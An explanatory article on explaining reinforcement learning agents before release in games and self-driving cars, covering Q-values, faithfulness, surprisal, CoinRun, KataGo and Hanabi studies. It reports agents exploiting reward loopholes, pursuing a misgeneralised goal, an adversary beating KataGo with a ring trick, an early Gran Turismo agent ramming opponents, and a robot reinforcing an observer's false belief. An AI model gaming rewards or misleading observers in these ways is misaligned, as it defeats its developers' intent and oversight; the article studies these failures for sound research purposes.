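# Explaining unpredictable reinforcement learning agents before their release in games and self-driving cars

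## How a learning agent comes to act, and the argument for explaining it before release

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) lists autonomous driving, robotics, stock trading and video games among the uses of RL. The method can produce very capable agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to work out why such agents act as they do.

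### From rewards to a decision

In the *Introduction* chapter of their RL textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto distinguish RL from supervised learning. In supervised learning, someone supplies the correct answer for each example, while an RL agent has to find out which actions are right by trying them.

Take a car behind a slow vehicle on a two-lane road. The state is the situation at one moment: the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front, whether anything is coming the other way. An agent on a real road senses only part of the state, and that part is its observation. Here the agent has two actions, follow or overtake. The designers set the reward, which is one point for each metre of progress and minus 1,000 points for a collision, which also ends the drive. (The numbers in this example are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

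The agent tries to maximise the rewards it can expect over the whole drive, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, one per second, the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9, a metre gained ten seconds after the first reward counts for about a third of a metre. If every reward is r and the drive never ends, the sum is r / (1 − γ), a result Sutton and Barto give in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

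An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the discounted total reward it will receive if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterward.

Suppose the slow vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, the open road allows 15, and a no-passing zone begins just ahead, so a car that doesn't overtake now will stay behind. Following earns 10 points every second, so its Q-value is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Overtaking earns 15 points every second, for a total of 150 if it succeeds, but one attempt in fifty ends immediately in a head-on collision, which loses 1,000 points. The Q-value of overtaking is therefore 0.98 × 150 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 127. This is higher than 100, so the agent overtakes.

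The car accepts a one-in-fifty chance of a head-on crash because of the penalty and discount factor the design team picked, though nobody on the team decided that this risk was acceptable. With a penalty of 3,000, the score for overtaking drops to 87 and the car keeps following. It also keeps following with the old penalty and a discount factor of 0, which counts only the next second, because overtaking then scores −5.3 and following scores 10. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. In their chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. When the reward doesn't specify a method, the agent has to learn one in training.

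Training also has to supply the odds, because the agent does not start out knowing that one attempt in fifty goes wrong. Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a running estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the value implied by the last step and the agent's current estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for overtaking is 120. A clean pass implies a value of 15 + 0.9 × 150 = 150, which raises the estimate to 123. A collision implies a value of −1,000, which would instead lower the estimate from 120 to 8. The agent then prefers to follow, and overtakes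 only when it experiments. It takes ten clean passes to bring the estimate for overtaking back above 100. Two agents with the same code and the same rewards could finish training with opposite habits because one of them crashed near the end.

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) applied the same method, Q-learning, to a less tidy setting, the driving simulator CARLA. Every fifth of a second, the agent read seven features, such as its speed and the gap to an object, and chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It earned 1 point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal. It lost 0.1 per decision, 0.4 for standing still unnecessarily, 1 for a minor hazard such as touching the lane edge, and 100 for leaving the road. The discount factor was 0.98. In one state on the route, driving straight on with the throttle open had a Q-value of 32.53, and braking while steering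 left had a Q-value 6.14 higher, so the agent braked and steered left. It learned this preference through hundreds of thousands of small corrections. A rule-based teacher supplied some demonstrations during training, but no line of code instructed the agent to brake at that spot.

### Why reading the network does not settle the matter

That agent kept its Q-values in a table, where a developer can look up any of them. Tables become impractical as tasks grow. Seven features with ten possible readings each make ten million states, and a camera image has far more than seven features. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes its output from the observation using many adjustable parameters, or weights, and can generalise to inputs absent from its training.

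The drawback is that a neural network is hard to interpret. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) point out in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* that a weight carries information only in relation to the weights in all the other layers, and that two networks with different weights can behave much alike. So no single weight has a meaning that a developer could look up. If a network drove the car in the overtaking example, its developer could still print out the 127 and the 100, but the printout would not show whether the 127 depended on the empty oncoming lane or on something irrelevant that happened to go with empty lanes in training.

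Researchers can still work out part of what an agent's weights do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They examined all 96 of its channels, each a grid of internal activity laid over the board, and could label all but 21. In 59 of the channels they found the agent's planned moves. When they wiped the stored contents of those 59, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. They also understood the mechanism well enough to alter it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening certain weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. However, this took a team a great deal of manual work on a small agent whose internal grids line up with the squares of a board, and a street scene has no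 such squares.

### Kinds of explanation

Most researchers therefore look for an account of the agent that is shorter than its weights. *TREX* (2026) sets out the two most widely used distinctions between explanations. The first is between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. For an intrinsic explanation, developers restrict the policy from the start to a form people can follow, such as a small decision tree. For a post-hoc explanation, they train an opaque network for performance and then apply a separate method to interpret it. The second distinction is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the car pulled out at this moment behind this lorry. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for instance that the car overtakes whenever the oncoming lane is clear for 200 metres.

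Any kind of explanation can be wrong about the agent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software, separates plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. An explanation can have either without the other. Drivers would find "The car overtook because the lorry was slow" plausible even if the network had in fact responded to the lorry's colour. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They also argue that a claim that a model is interpretable by design has to be tested. Because every explanation simplifies and so will be inaccurate somewhere, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether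 an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with fidelity, a narrower measure of how often a simplified copy of a policy makes the same choices as the original. A copy can match nearly all of the original's choices but compute them differently.

Beyond these distinctions, the field has no agreed classification. Saulières (2026) found no consensus after reviewing more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, and proposes sorting methods by what they explain and how they explain it. The "what" can be the policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. An earlier survey with the same main title, by Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), sorts methods by the part of the learning process that an explanation draws on: the features behind an action, the training experience and the task, or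 long-term behaviour. The two schemes classify some well-known methods differently. For example, Saulières treats a decision tree trained to copy a network as an explanation of the policy, whereas Milani and colleagues place it under the features behind single actions. The two surveys' counts of "global" or "policy-level" methods therefore measure different things.

### The argument in four premises

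The argument for explaining an agent before its release depends on four claims. Researchers seldom state all four together, but each appears in the literature, and each could be false.

1. Trained agents sometimes act in ways that the people around them do not expect. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, say this happens often where rewards are sparse or safety is at stake, and Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a policy may hit on an approach its operators had not foreseen. The premise is false if people who know an agent's task and reward can reliably forecast what it will do in situations they have not seen it face.

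2. Such actions confuse players and can contribute to crashes. This fails if players take odd behaviour in their stride and if unexpected manoeuvres play no part in the collisions of automated cars.

3. Testing and proof cannot yet rule such actions out, since tests cover only the situations that somebody tried and proofs become too expensive for large networks and long drives. Milani and colleagues name the difficulty of verifying and predicting RL agents as a frequent obstacle to using them in the real world. A method that certified good behaviour in every situation an agent will meet, at a cost developers could bear, would make the premise false.

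4. Explanations obtained before release let people find faults, and then repair, restrict or withhold the agent. Elashkin and Grumberg describe a small navigation agent that would turn into a wall if its orientation changed, a flaw that standard evaluation had hidden. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) makes the link to repair, on the ground that knowing how a policy fails can guide better training. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, call debugging a core application of such methods, though their own trial with users gave mixed results. The premise is false if developers with explanations catch no more faults than developers with only recordings and test scores, or if they catch more and can do nothing about them.

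If all four premises hold, developers have good reason to study explanations of an agent before releasing it. Only the fourth, however, is a reason to choose explanation over other remedies. The first three establish a danger that current checks do not rule out, and they would equally support a shield (a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs) or a decision to keep the agent off the road.

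The fourth is also where faithfulness matters most. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want developers to explain an agent's actions well enough that the people responsible feel confident deploying it. Milani and colleagues caution that a plausible explanation can also raise trust when it isn't based on the agent's actual decision process. The argument therefore holds only if an explanation of a faulty agent can lower that confidence.

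## What it means for an agent's action to be unpredictable

The first premise of the argument is about what people expect, and different people expect different things of the same agent. An action is therefore unpredictable to someone in particular, given what that person knows. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a study from the self-driving car company Waymo, apply a measure from information theory called surprisal. If an observer gave an action x the probability P(x) before it happened, the observer's surprise is

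S(x) = −log P(x)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An action the observer was certain of scores 0 bits, an action to which the observer gave a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an automated car brakes hard under a railway bridge. The driver behind sees no obstacle and gave hard braking a probability of 1 in 1,000, so his surprise is about 10 bits. An engineer at the company has logs of 50 earlier trips under the bridge, and the car braked on 45 of them. She therefore gave the braking a probability of 0.9, and her surprise is 0.15 bits. If the car had driven straight through, her surprise would have been 3.3 bits, and the driver would have noticed nothing unusual. However, the driver is the one who has to stop in time, and he can't use the engineer's logs to predict the braking.

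Real observers don't record the probabilities they assign to what might happen next, so Dinparastdjadid and colleagues substitute a neural network trained on recorded traffic. It forecasts a probability distribution over each vehicle's future position. In one recorded event, a car braked abruptly midway through a right turn and the car behind had to respond. The team compared the leading car's actual position with the forecast from one second earlier. They also computed Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an event changes the observer's beliefs.

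The engineer knows more than the driver. She can tell from her logs that the car brakes under this bridge, but not whether it responds to the shadow or to a change in the road surface, so she can't be sure what it will do there at night. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much observers can infer from such records. In its example, an agent chooses between two treatments for a disease, and observers have complete statistics on the outcomes of each. The agent then moves to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit the records equally well but favour opposite treatments for these patients. Observers can only place the agent's preference for one treatment over the other between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so they can't rule out either choice.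 In other cases they can rule some choices out. These results assume an agent that picks the best action according to an internal model that is accurate for the recorded conditions.

### Chance built into the policy

Some agents are designed to act randomly, drawing each action from the policy's probabilities. Randomness lets an agent try different actions during training. In some games it is also a good strategy, since anyone can beat a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks rock.

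For such an agent, an observer's average surprise splits into two parts. Write π(a) for the probability with which the agent takes action a, and q(a) for the probability the observer gives it. Then

−Σ π(a) log q(a) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) + Σ π(a) log [π(a) / q(a)]

The first term on the right is the randomness of the policy itself, which remains even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. The second is the extra surprise caused by the observer's wrong probabilities, and it falls to zero when q matches π. Suppose a car brakes at random on 10% of approaches to a junction, and the driver behind expects this on 0.1% of them. The driver's average surprise is then about 1 bit per approach, with 0.47 bits from the policy's randomness and 0.53 from the driver's wrong estimate.

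Explaining a single randomly drawn action may be pointless. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) imagine a music service that answers 10% of all requests with "The Final Countdown". The song is a reasonable choice on any one occasion, so only the recurring pattern needs explaining.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then by reinforcement learning against itself. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that the stone AlphaGo placed on move 37 of the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, that stone was in the right place to win the game.

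After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits of surprise for an observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a person. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he went on to win. Many terrible moves are just as improbable, so a developer cannot tell from a high surprise score whether an agent has found something new or blundered. The professionals watching move 37 could not tell at first either.

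Professional Go offers indirect evidence that people can get used to an agent's unfamiliar style of play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured their "tension", meaning how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on each other. Tension in human games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high, close to the level of Leela Zero, a strong Go program. However, the rise began before AlphaGo, when weaker programs were already improving, and the study did not test whether professionals can now forecast a program's moves.

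### The wrong goal in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward available. The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dealt with the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

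Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward was correct, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points. The researchers distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

They also investigated which wrong goal the agent had learned. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not heading for the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to those values. A developer relying on the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin did not matter, but wrongly predicted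 that the agent would stop at the wall.

Test scores can hide the problem. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a script that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to correct the behaviour. Both changes require a developer to suspect that the coin's position matters.

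Later researchers have looked for remedies that don't depend on such a suspicion. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) first shows why ordinary training can miss the fault. If total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and the intended and wrong goals call for different actions in a share α of the training levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. That agent can pass as fully trained if training stops within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε. In two of the three maze games tested, the wrong goal persisted until the two goals called for different actions in about 10% of the levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

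The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. The strongest version learned the intended goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. This version calculated the exact best score for each level, which is feasible for a small maze. When the same method estimated that score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in one of the games.

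The wrong goals that agents learn also follow patterns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some of them on two different objects in turn. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Training did not require consistent choices between these pairs, but a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, was enough to predict which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. Brown and Young also built a model that accurately forecasts these preferences from the training history alone. These results come from toy mazes, but they suggest that agents in unfamiliar conditions do not simply behave erratically.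 Much of the surprise in such cases comes from the observer's incomplete knowledge of how the agent was trained.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Even a highly skilled agent with the right goal can fail in a kind of situation it rarely met in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for such situations in games played by KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

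The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting the program to form a large ring of stones and leave the ring open to capture. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. The second defence was nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining, and the third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table gives the results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. "Visits" are the positions that the defending program examines before each move.

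| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| More such positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
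| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. After nine rounds of retraining, the program almost never lost to the separately trained attack once it searched more deeply. But a new adversary beat every defended program at some setting where the program played at a top-human or superhuman level, usually with a variation on the ring that a person could easily handle.

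The transformer result also ruled out an explanation from KataGo's developer, who had suggested that its convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A program without a convolutional network had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself.

### Hard cases for the definition

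An agent with no randomness can still be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a positive constant. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives 1/λ as the approximate time beyond which forecasts become effectively meaningless. If λ is 1 per second, an error of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about nine seconds, and measuring ten times more precisely delays this by only 2.3 seconds. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes similar sensitivity in trained agents. In simulated control tasks under leading RL policies, two starting states only 0.0001 apart led to very different trajectories.

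The definition accounts for this as long as it includes a time horizon. Anyone who has the network and its exact input can compute the next action, so its surprise is 0 bits, but nobody can measure the world precisely enough to compute an action a minute ahead.

The opposite case is an agent that chooses each action by tossing a coin that everyone knows is fair. Each action carries 1 bit of surprise, even for the agent's designer, but the Bayesian surprise is zero because no toss changes what anyone believes about the agent. People may reasonably call such an agent's actions unpredictable and still say they understand the agent perfectly well.

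People's sense of how predictable a system is cannot reliably substitute for either measure. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people use a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. More randomness in the program made their predictions less accurate, but they did not rate it as less predictable. Explanations changed the ratings but did not affect how accurate their predictions were.

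### What an explanation could change

An explanation can only reduce the surprise that comes from the observer's ignorance. If an agent acts at random, an explanation can give the correct probability of each action but can't predict which one the agent will take next. For a move like AlphaGo's, it would have to show why a stone will matter a hundred moves later. That would be hard, but useful, because a brilliant move and a blunder can be equally surprising.

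Goal misgeneralisation looks like the best candidate. The developer's mistaken belief ("it goes for the coin") and the correction ("it goes right") are both short, and both fit the agent's behaviour on ordinary training levels. An explanation that showed the agent ignoring the coin could reveal the mistake before anyone moved the coin. It would have to describe the policy that chooses the actions, which the critic in CoinRun did not.

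Explanations are less likely to help with rare failures. A local explanation requires a specific situation, and nobody had the positions where KataGo fails until an adversary produced them. A global explanation might have exposed a faulty rule for judging rings of stones, but researchers have not confirmed the cause even with many examples of the failure to study. So far they have ruled out one cause and suspect another.

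Predictability does not make an agent safe. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can be predictable. An engineer who has read the Q-values of the overtaking car from the previous section knows that it will pull out every time. The decision gives her 0 bits of surprise, but one attempt in fifty still ends in a crash. A robotaxi that always brakes too hard near cyclists also fails predictably. The engineer's knowledge helps only if she uses it to change the car or keep it off the road.

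Making an agent act as people expect can do harm if their expectations are wrong. In *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024), a simulated robot earned extra reward for matching the forecasts of an observer who began with a false belief about where the robot was going. When this reward outweighed the robot's other objectives, its movements matched the forecasts more closely and strengthened the false belief.

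## How unpredictable agents affect people who play games

Part of the argument's second premise is that agents confuse game players when they act unexpectedly. Cooperative games are a good way to test this claim, because a player who misreads a teammate can lose points for the whole team.

### The Hanabi experiment of 2021

Hanabi is a card game in which the players work together and nobody can see their own hand. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing the partner. The cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one pile per colour in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team starts with eight hints and can get more by discarding. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and a perfect game scores 25. Since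 players may say nothing else about the cards, they read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, a partner who points out a single red card probably wants it played.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 adults play three games with each of two AI teammates, SmartBot and Other-Play. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned by RL, using a method meant to help it play well with strangers. The order of the agents varied, and participants didn't know which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

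Scores did not differ statistically significantly between the two agents (p = 0.71). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, because there were few participants and their scores varied widely, but it gives no reason to think Other-Play was worse. Participants still favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions comparing the agents directly, including which one they preferred, trusted, understood and found reliable. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort, and some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After Other-Play failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

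Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, but all three still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot.

Most of the hostility came from experienced players. The ten participants who rated themselves as less experienced gave the two agents similar marks. The other 19 rated SmartBot about as the novices did, but gave Other-Play much lower marks for teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner they can't read, while novices have fewer expectations for the agent to violate.

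The two agents differed in their whole style of play, so the experiment can't show that unpredictability alone caused the dislike. However, the way such agents train is a good reason to suspect that it did.

### How two copies of an agent arrive at a private code

Developers often train a Hanabi agent by self-play, in which the agent's only partner is a copy of itself. Suppose that early in training, when both copies act almost at random, one hints "red" and the other happens to discard its fifth card. The card is useless, so the team does slightly better than usual, and the update makes both the hint and the discard that followed it more likely. After many repetitions, "red" means "discard your fifth card". Another training run might have settled on "yellow", which would have worked just as well. The reward depends only on the score, so nothing in training favours a code that a person could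 guess. A human partner who gets the hint "red" may assume that one of their red cards is playable, play it, and use up one of the team's three allowed mistakes.

Siu and colleagues collected published scores that show how poorly such codes can work with unfamiliar partners. SAD and SAD+AUX are two versions of an earlier learned agent.

| Agent | Average score with a copy of itself | With AI partners it had not trained with | With people |
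|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The scores come from tests run under different conditions, so small differences between them mean little. But SAD lost almost all its points when its partner changed. SAD+AUX did well with unfamiliar AI partners and still did poorly with people, so a developer who tested it only with other programs would have missed the problem.

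Other-Play relabels the colours differently for each partner during training, which breaks any convention that depends on a particular colour. Some Other-Play agents still used colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. Relabelling can't remove that convention if it works the same way for every colour. The method also assumes that the partner has prepared in the same way for playing with strangers. Human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards, but the participants could do neither with the agent.

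### The larger study of 2025

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) did not reproduce the preference for the rule-based agent. In this Hanabi study, 241 people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about the same. Some of the agents they liked best were trained by off-belief learning, an RL method that starts from what a hint literally reveals, so that agents don't rely on arbitrary codes. People therefore don't object to teammates just because they are learned. The results may differ from those of 2021 partly because the earlier group included many experienced players, and they were the ones who disliked Other-Play.

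The researchers also tested whether a developer could predict people's preferences without recruiting anyone. They measured each agent on its own or with other programs and compared these measures with the human ratings. The final score of the human-AI team predicted preferences less well than three other measures: how varied the agent's actions were, how far its strategy dominated those of other agents, and how well it teamed with other AI. These are correlations across a limited set of agents in one card game, so they don't show that making an agent's actions more or less varied would make people like it.

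In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people chose one AI partner from each pair in a task where the person and the AI both pursued targets. Neither the person's score nor the AI's had much effect on the choice, though people preferred partners whose score was close to their own. When there were many targets, how well people understood the AI's intent helped predict which partner they chose.

### What game designers ask for

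Most characters in commercial games are opponents or bystanders, and their designers have had decades to learn what players will tolerate. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who create such characters, 11 at game studios and six at industrial research labs.

The designers said players need "readability". One explained that an enemy in a shooting game is there to be beaten, so the player has to be able to anticipate its moves and notice when it has spotted them. Another interviewee said that once someone watching a game starts to ask why the AI did something, the developer has to explain it. Players mistake behaviour they can't read for stupidity. A common remedy is the "bark", a short spoken line such as "He's behind the crates!", which tells the player what the character is doing. Designers also use barks to make a simple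 decision system seem to reason. A bark only has to be plausible to the player, who loses nothing if it misrepresents what the program computed, but such a bark would mislead a developer looking for a fault.

Seven of the 17 interviewees stressed control over what a character does. RL makes this harder because the designer sets a goal, trains the agent, looks at the result and tries again. Three people who worked with RL said they could not predict an agent's behaviour from its training graphs, and one said suspiciously high rewards had come from agents exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. One designer's most important test was "Is it fun?" Interviewees also wanted opponents that suit the player's ability, and two said it is harder to build an effective opponent for a novice than for an expert.

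An RL agent can meet at least some of these demands. In *DeepCrawl*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) built a dungeon game for phones in which RL agents control every enemy. They required the enemies to be credible, by which they meant that players can predict their actions and interpret them as intelligent. The enemies also had to be imperfect, because early versions were unbeatable and no fun. Finally, they had to differ from one another in how they fight.

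The team made the agents imperfect partly by training them against an opponent that moved at random. They also had each enemy draw its actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If the network gives attacking a 70% probability and retreating 20%, the enemy retreats one time in five, even when attacking is better. To vary the agents, the team changed their strength, dexterity and defence before training and let each type learn a strategy that suited its attributes. The archer and the warrior both learned from the same reward, which was mainly for winning with health left.

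Ten keen gamers played for about an hour each and then rated statements from 1 to 7. On average, they gave 6.2 to the statement that the enemies followed a strategy, 2.0 to the statement that the enemies made counterintuitive moves, and 5.8 for fun. So enemies that act partly at random did not seem erratic to these players. However, the sample was small, and nobody played a version with hand-written enemies for comparison.

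### Learned agents in games on sale

Gran Turismo Sophy, an RL agent that drives in the PlayStation racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, shows how much a learned agent may need to change before people play against it. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that in internal tests a week before its first public races against top players in July 2021, Sophy rammed opponents on purpose and blocked them aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that stewards would disqualify it. The team changed the reward and trained new agents within the week. Sophy lost the July event by 86 points to 70 and won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

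The reward was hard to get right because racing etiquette has no exact rules. Human stewards watch the replay and judge each contact in context, and the team had no set of past rulings to train on. Sophy hit people's cars if the penalties were too weak, but it also had to drive assertively enough to hold its line. The final reward had eight components, which the team balanced over years of experiments.

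Sophy became a permanent part of the game in November 2023. Since March 2025, players have been able to choose its car and tuning and set the rates of tyre wear and fuel use. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 in a paid expansion. To extend Sophy to hundreds of cars, developers used SHAP, an explanation method that scores how much each input contributes to an output. They learned that a car's drivetrain mattered a great deal and that its dry weight was a poor guide to how it behaves in a race, but the ramming was caught by testers.

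Other studios use the learned policy for a narrower task. In the football game *EA SPORTS FC 26*, EA (2026) uses RL for the goalkeeper's positioning. Here the rule-based agent was the less believable one. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) write that the hand-coded keeper they set out to replace looked unreal because it switched abruptly between modes. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) reports a blind test with only one participant, an experienced player who faced the two keepers in 400 very short games and found the learned one "much more realistic" and more enjoyable.

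EA tests the goalkeeper in more than 300 set situations, and designers can give feedback. If players find a trick that reliably scores, Sestini and colleagues can retrain the goalkeeper on that situation in two to four hours, but repeated corrections increase the risk that it loses skills it learned earlier. They also say that RL agents often behave as black boxes and that the industry still lacks a systematic way to evaluate them.

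The enemy robots in the shooter *ARC Raiders* learned to move through RL. In the conference talk *Learning to Move*, Singh-Blom (2026), the machine learning research lead at the game's maker, Embark Studios, presents robots that learned to walk, run and stumble in a physics simulation. 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI* reports that the studio combines this learned movement with behaviour trees, decision structures that developers write by hand. A robot may therefore stumble in a way nobody animated, while designers still control what it tries to do.

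These accounts come mostly from the companies that sell the games, and they cover only agents that were released. Developers would have changed or dropped agents that baffled testers, as they did with the early Sophy. So successful releases can't show that unpredictable agents are harmless, but they show that developers can often deal with the problem by testing and retraining.

### Surprise that players enjoy

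Many players want to be surprised. Sestini and colleagues began *DeepCrawl* partly because classical techniques produce "predictable, static" characters, but they then required their own enemies to be predictable. In Epic Games Store's *How ARC Raiders lets you thrive in a post apocalyptic world*, the executive producer names unpredictability as one of the game's central ideas, although much of it comes from other players. In FRVR's *Embark says Arc Raiders robots don't learn on player data*, Embark's machine learning lead describes how developers watch players' clips and look for changes that will surprise players. An agent that nobody can predict might therefore be an asset in a game meant to surprise people.

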